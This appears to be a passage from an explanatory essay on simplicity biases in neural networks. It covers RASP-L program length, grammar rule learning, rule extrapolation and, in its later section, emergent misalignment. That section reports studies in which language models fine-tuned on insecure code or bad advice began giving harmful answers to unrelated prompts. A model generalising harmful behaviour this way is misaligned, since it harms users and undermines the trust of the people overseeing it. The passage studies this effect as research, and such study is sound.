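In 2023 Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed a different measure of simplicity for transformers. It uses RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. They conjectured that transformers tend to handle inputs longer than those they were trained on if a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of the language, solves the task at every length. Copying a list of distinct items has a short program, and transformers trained on short lists could copy longer ones. Parity and ordinary addition have no short program, and transformers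 failed on longer inputs. Reversing the digits in the sums and marking their positions allows a shorter program, and with these changes transformers could add longer numbers.

In 2025 Xinting Huang and colleagues developed this idea into a theorem about idealized transformers. They proved that, for a large family of tasks, a learner eventually generalizes to longer inputs if it picks the simplest transformer that fits its training data. Their measure of simplicity is based mainly on the size of the transformer's parameters. Their experiments on algorithmic tasks and artificial languages mostly agreed with the theory.

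Degree and RASP-L length can give different predictions about which function a transformer will learn. Abbe and colleagues report that Zhou's group trained transformers on a logical "and" of all the inputs, found that they did not learn the lowest-degree function, and conjectured that they had learned the one with the shortest RASP-L program. Abbe and colleagues regard this as a special case that arises when there are few or no irrelevant inputs. Their own experiments support this view for parity, where adding irrelevant inputs quickly restored the preference for low degree.

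### Two rules of grammar

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the rule that looks more complicated is the right one. "My walrus does move" becomes a question when "does" moves to the front. A network could learn a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, or a hierarchical rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary and so depends on how phrases fit inside one another. Both rules fit all the questions in the training data, but they differ on sentences such as "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule moves "doesn't" instead of "does".

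The researchers trained transformers from scratch on this task and four similar ones, with several training objectives. In language modelling, the network learns to predict every word of the statement and the question, while the other objectives train it to predict only part of this, such as the question or its first word. Nearly all the networks did almost perfectly on sentences like those in training, but only those trained on language modelling consistently learned the hierarchical rule. On English questions, these networks chose the right auxiliary for about 75 percent of the new sentences on average.

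Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the hierarchical rule is simpler once a grammar has to account for whole sentences. To test this, they used a task in which a verb must agree with a noun, as in "my zebra by the yaks swims". The linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, which would give "swim". They wrote grammars for both rules and added two extreme ones. The one-state grammar allows any kind of word to follow any other, and the flat grammar is a list of all the sentence types in the training data. Their prior penalized grammars with many symbols and rules. The table shows the logarithm of prior times fit, where higher is better:

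| Grammar | 120 sentence types | 12 sentence types |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −1006 | −203 |
| Linear | −1235 | −220 |
| Flat | −5141 | −311 |
| One-state | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the hierarchical grammar does best, and transformers trained on those types chose the correct main verb almost every time. With 12 types, the one-state grammar does best, and transformers chose the correct verb about half the time, so they preferred neither rule. Ahuja and colleagues present this as a correlation and do not claim that the transformers contain such grammars.

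The match depends on how the data are counted. The researchers counted each sentence type once, to compare sentence structures rather than word frequencies. But the transformers saw 50,000 sentences, or about 417 of each of the 120 types. If each type counts $n$ times, the hierarchical grammar scores $-367 - 639n$ and the linear grammar scores $-619 - 616n$. The linear grammar fits slightly better, so it scores higher from $n = 11$ onward. An ideal Bayesian learner that counted every sentence would therefore have preferred the linear grammar. With 12 types, the hierarchical grammar still scores higher than the linear one, so that comparison also depends on including the one-state grammar.

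The result for training objectives is better supported. It resembles the block example with jigsaw puzzles, in which a wider range of data favoured the longer rule. A wider task was enough to produce this effect in the transformers, without data about the whole universe.

Both rules can also exist in the same network. By switching off components of a partly trained transformer, Ahuja and colleagues found one subnetwork that followed the hierarchical rule and another that followed the linear rule. When they supplemented the 100,000 training examples with 10,000 that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find the linear-rule subnetwork.

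### Prompts that break a rule

In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained networks on artificial languages that each obey two rules. In one language, every string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come first. The researchers then gave the network the beginning of a string to continue, such as "bbaab", which breaks the rule about order. The network can still obey the rule about numbers by adding one a. No string in training began this way, so the training data do not determine what the network should do.

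The table shows how often the completed string obeyed the rule that it was still possible to follow. LSTM and Mamba are networks that read a string in order and keep a running memory:

| Language | Rule to follow | Random symbols | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a's, then b's | Equal numbers | 15% | 38% | 30% | 66% |
| a's, then b's, then c's | Equal numbers | 0.3% | 7% | 10% | 19% |
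| Nested round and square brackets | Square brackets match | 13% | 54% | 64% | 98% |
| b's, then a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 100% | 96% | 7% |

Transformers did best on the first three languages and worst on the fourth, which requires telling odd numbers from even ones. Even with normal beginnings, they obeyed the fourth language's rule only 16 percent of the time, so their poor result is mainly a failure to learn the language. The differences support the empirical account's claim that what counts as simple depends on the network.

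Mészáros and colleagues also adapted Solomonoff's method to say what an ideal learner should do with such prompts. Each hypothesis $p_i$ gives probabilities for the next symbol after any beginning, including beginnings that it regards as impossible. The training data $D$ determine the weights of the hypotheses, which then predict the next symbol $x$:

$$P(x \mid \text{prompt}, D) = \sum_i w(i \mid D)\,p_i(x \mid \text{prompt}), \qquad w(i \mid D) \propto 2^{-K(p_i)}\,p_i(D).$$

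Two hypotheses can agree on every string in the language but disagree about what follows a string outside it, such as "bbaab". Training on more strings from the language can't distinguish them, so the prior still matters with unlimited training data, unlike in Solomonoff's convergence result.

The researchers argue informally that this ideal learner would extrapolate rules. As evidence, they point out that a transformer learned to put the a's before the b's first and to match the numbers only later. They consider the rule about order the simpler one, but no one can calculate the Kolmogorov complexities in the formula. The theory also uses the same prior for all learners, so it does not explain why LSTMs and transformers did well on different languages.

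### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on computer code with security flaws. The models then sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Other researchers produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports.

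If all the training examples are bad financial advice, a model can learn to give bad advice only about money or bad advice about everything. Both rules fit the data, but the narrow one needs an extra condition, so it may be more complex for a model that already has some representation of harmful behaviour.

Anna Soligo and colleagues compared the general and narrow solutions in 2026. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo's team showed that the general solution is much easier to reach, judging by how well each solution fits the training data for a given amount of change to the model (efficiency) and how well it survives small disturbances (stability).

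In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that broad misalignment usually increased as the models fitted the narrow data more closely. They also tested 29 learning schedules, which vary the size of the training steps over time, to look for one that would lead to the narrow solution. None produced a model that fitted the narrow data equally well and was clearly better aligned elsewhere. This supports the view that the general solution is easier to reach, although all 29 tests used the same model and financial data.

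Part of the effect may occur because fine-tuning weakens the models' earlier safety training. The researchers also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more broad misalignment than the highest-rated ones, but even the highest-rated ones caused some, which a preference for the general rule "give bad answers" does not explain.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that the models learn a single general rule. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representations. The fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

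If the models had learned to be harmful everywhere, distance should have mattered little. The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best result. But the pattern also appeared in many other layers.

The form of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as computer code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, misalignment fell by about half on average. They also compared the directions in which fine-tuning on different datasets had shifted the models' internal activity. The directions for medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the similarity for medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned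 Behaviour* reports that different narrow datasets change a model's parameters in similar ways. This may be compatible with Li and colleagues' results if similar changes occur mainly between datasets of similar form.

Measuring the effect is also difficult. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few harmless examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but most of this apparent effect came from differences in the length of the training responses. Mixing harmless examples into the fine-tuning data should work like adding mismatched pictures to the block data, because the harmless examples contradict the general rule. Studies disagree about whether this prevents broad misalignment, and *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement to the length of the test prompts. As of November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes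 the reason for the broad effects as contested.

Simplicity is therefore a plausible explanation for part of the effect. The evidence fits better with a model that extends harmful behaviour to similar prompts than with one that adopts it on all prompts.

### Which predictions came first

Almost any outcome can look like a preference for simplicity if one chooses the measure afterwards. The experiments differ a good deal in this respect:

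| Experiment | Measure of simplicity | When the researchers applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, numbers | Straight pieces needed to separate the classes | Before training |
| Shah and colleagues, joined images | None; they took digits to be simpler than photographs | Before training, by analogy |
| Marty and colleagues | Excess loss while learning each cue alone | Independently of the choice between cues, with the same kind of network |
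| Abbe and colleagues | Degree | Before training; the exceptions came from later experiments |
| Zhou's group | Length of a RASP-L program | Before training on the rewritten sums |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Prior probability of a grammar | Mostly afterwards, with a prior from 2011 |
| Mészáros and colleagues | Kolmogorov complexity | Afterwards, without measuring it |
| Soligo's group | Efficiency and stability of a solution | After the discovery of the broad effects |

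Li and colleagues could calculate their distances before fine-tuning, but they chose the best layer afterwards, and distance measures similarity and not simplicity.

The successful advance predictions mostly support the empirical account, because they were based on simplicity measures suited to particular networks or tasks. None were based on program length on a universal computer. That measure would probably have predicted the wrong function for the circle of 15 inputs.
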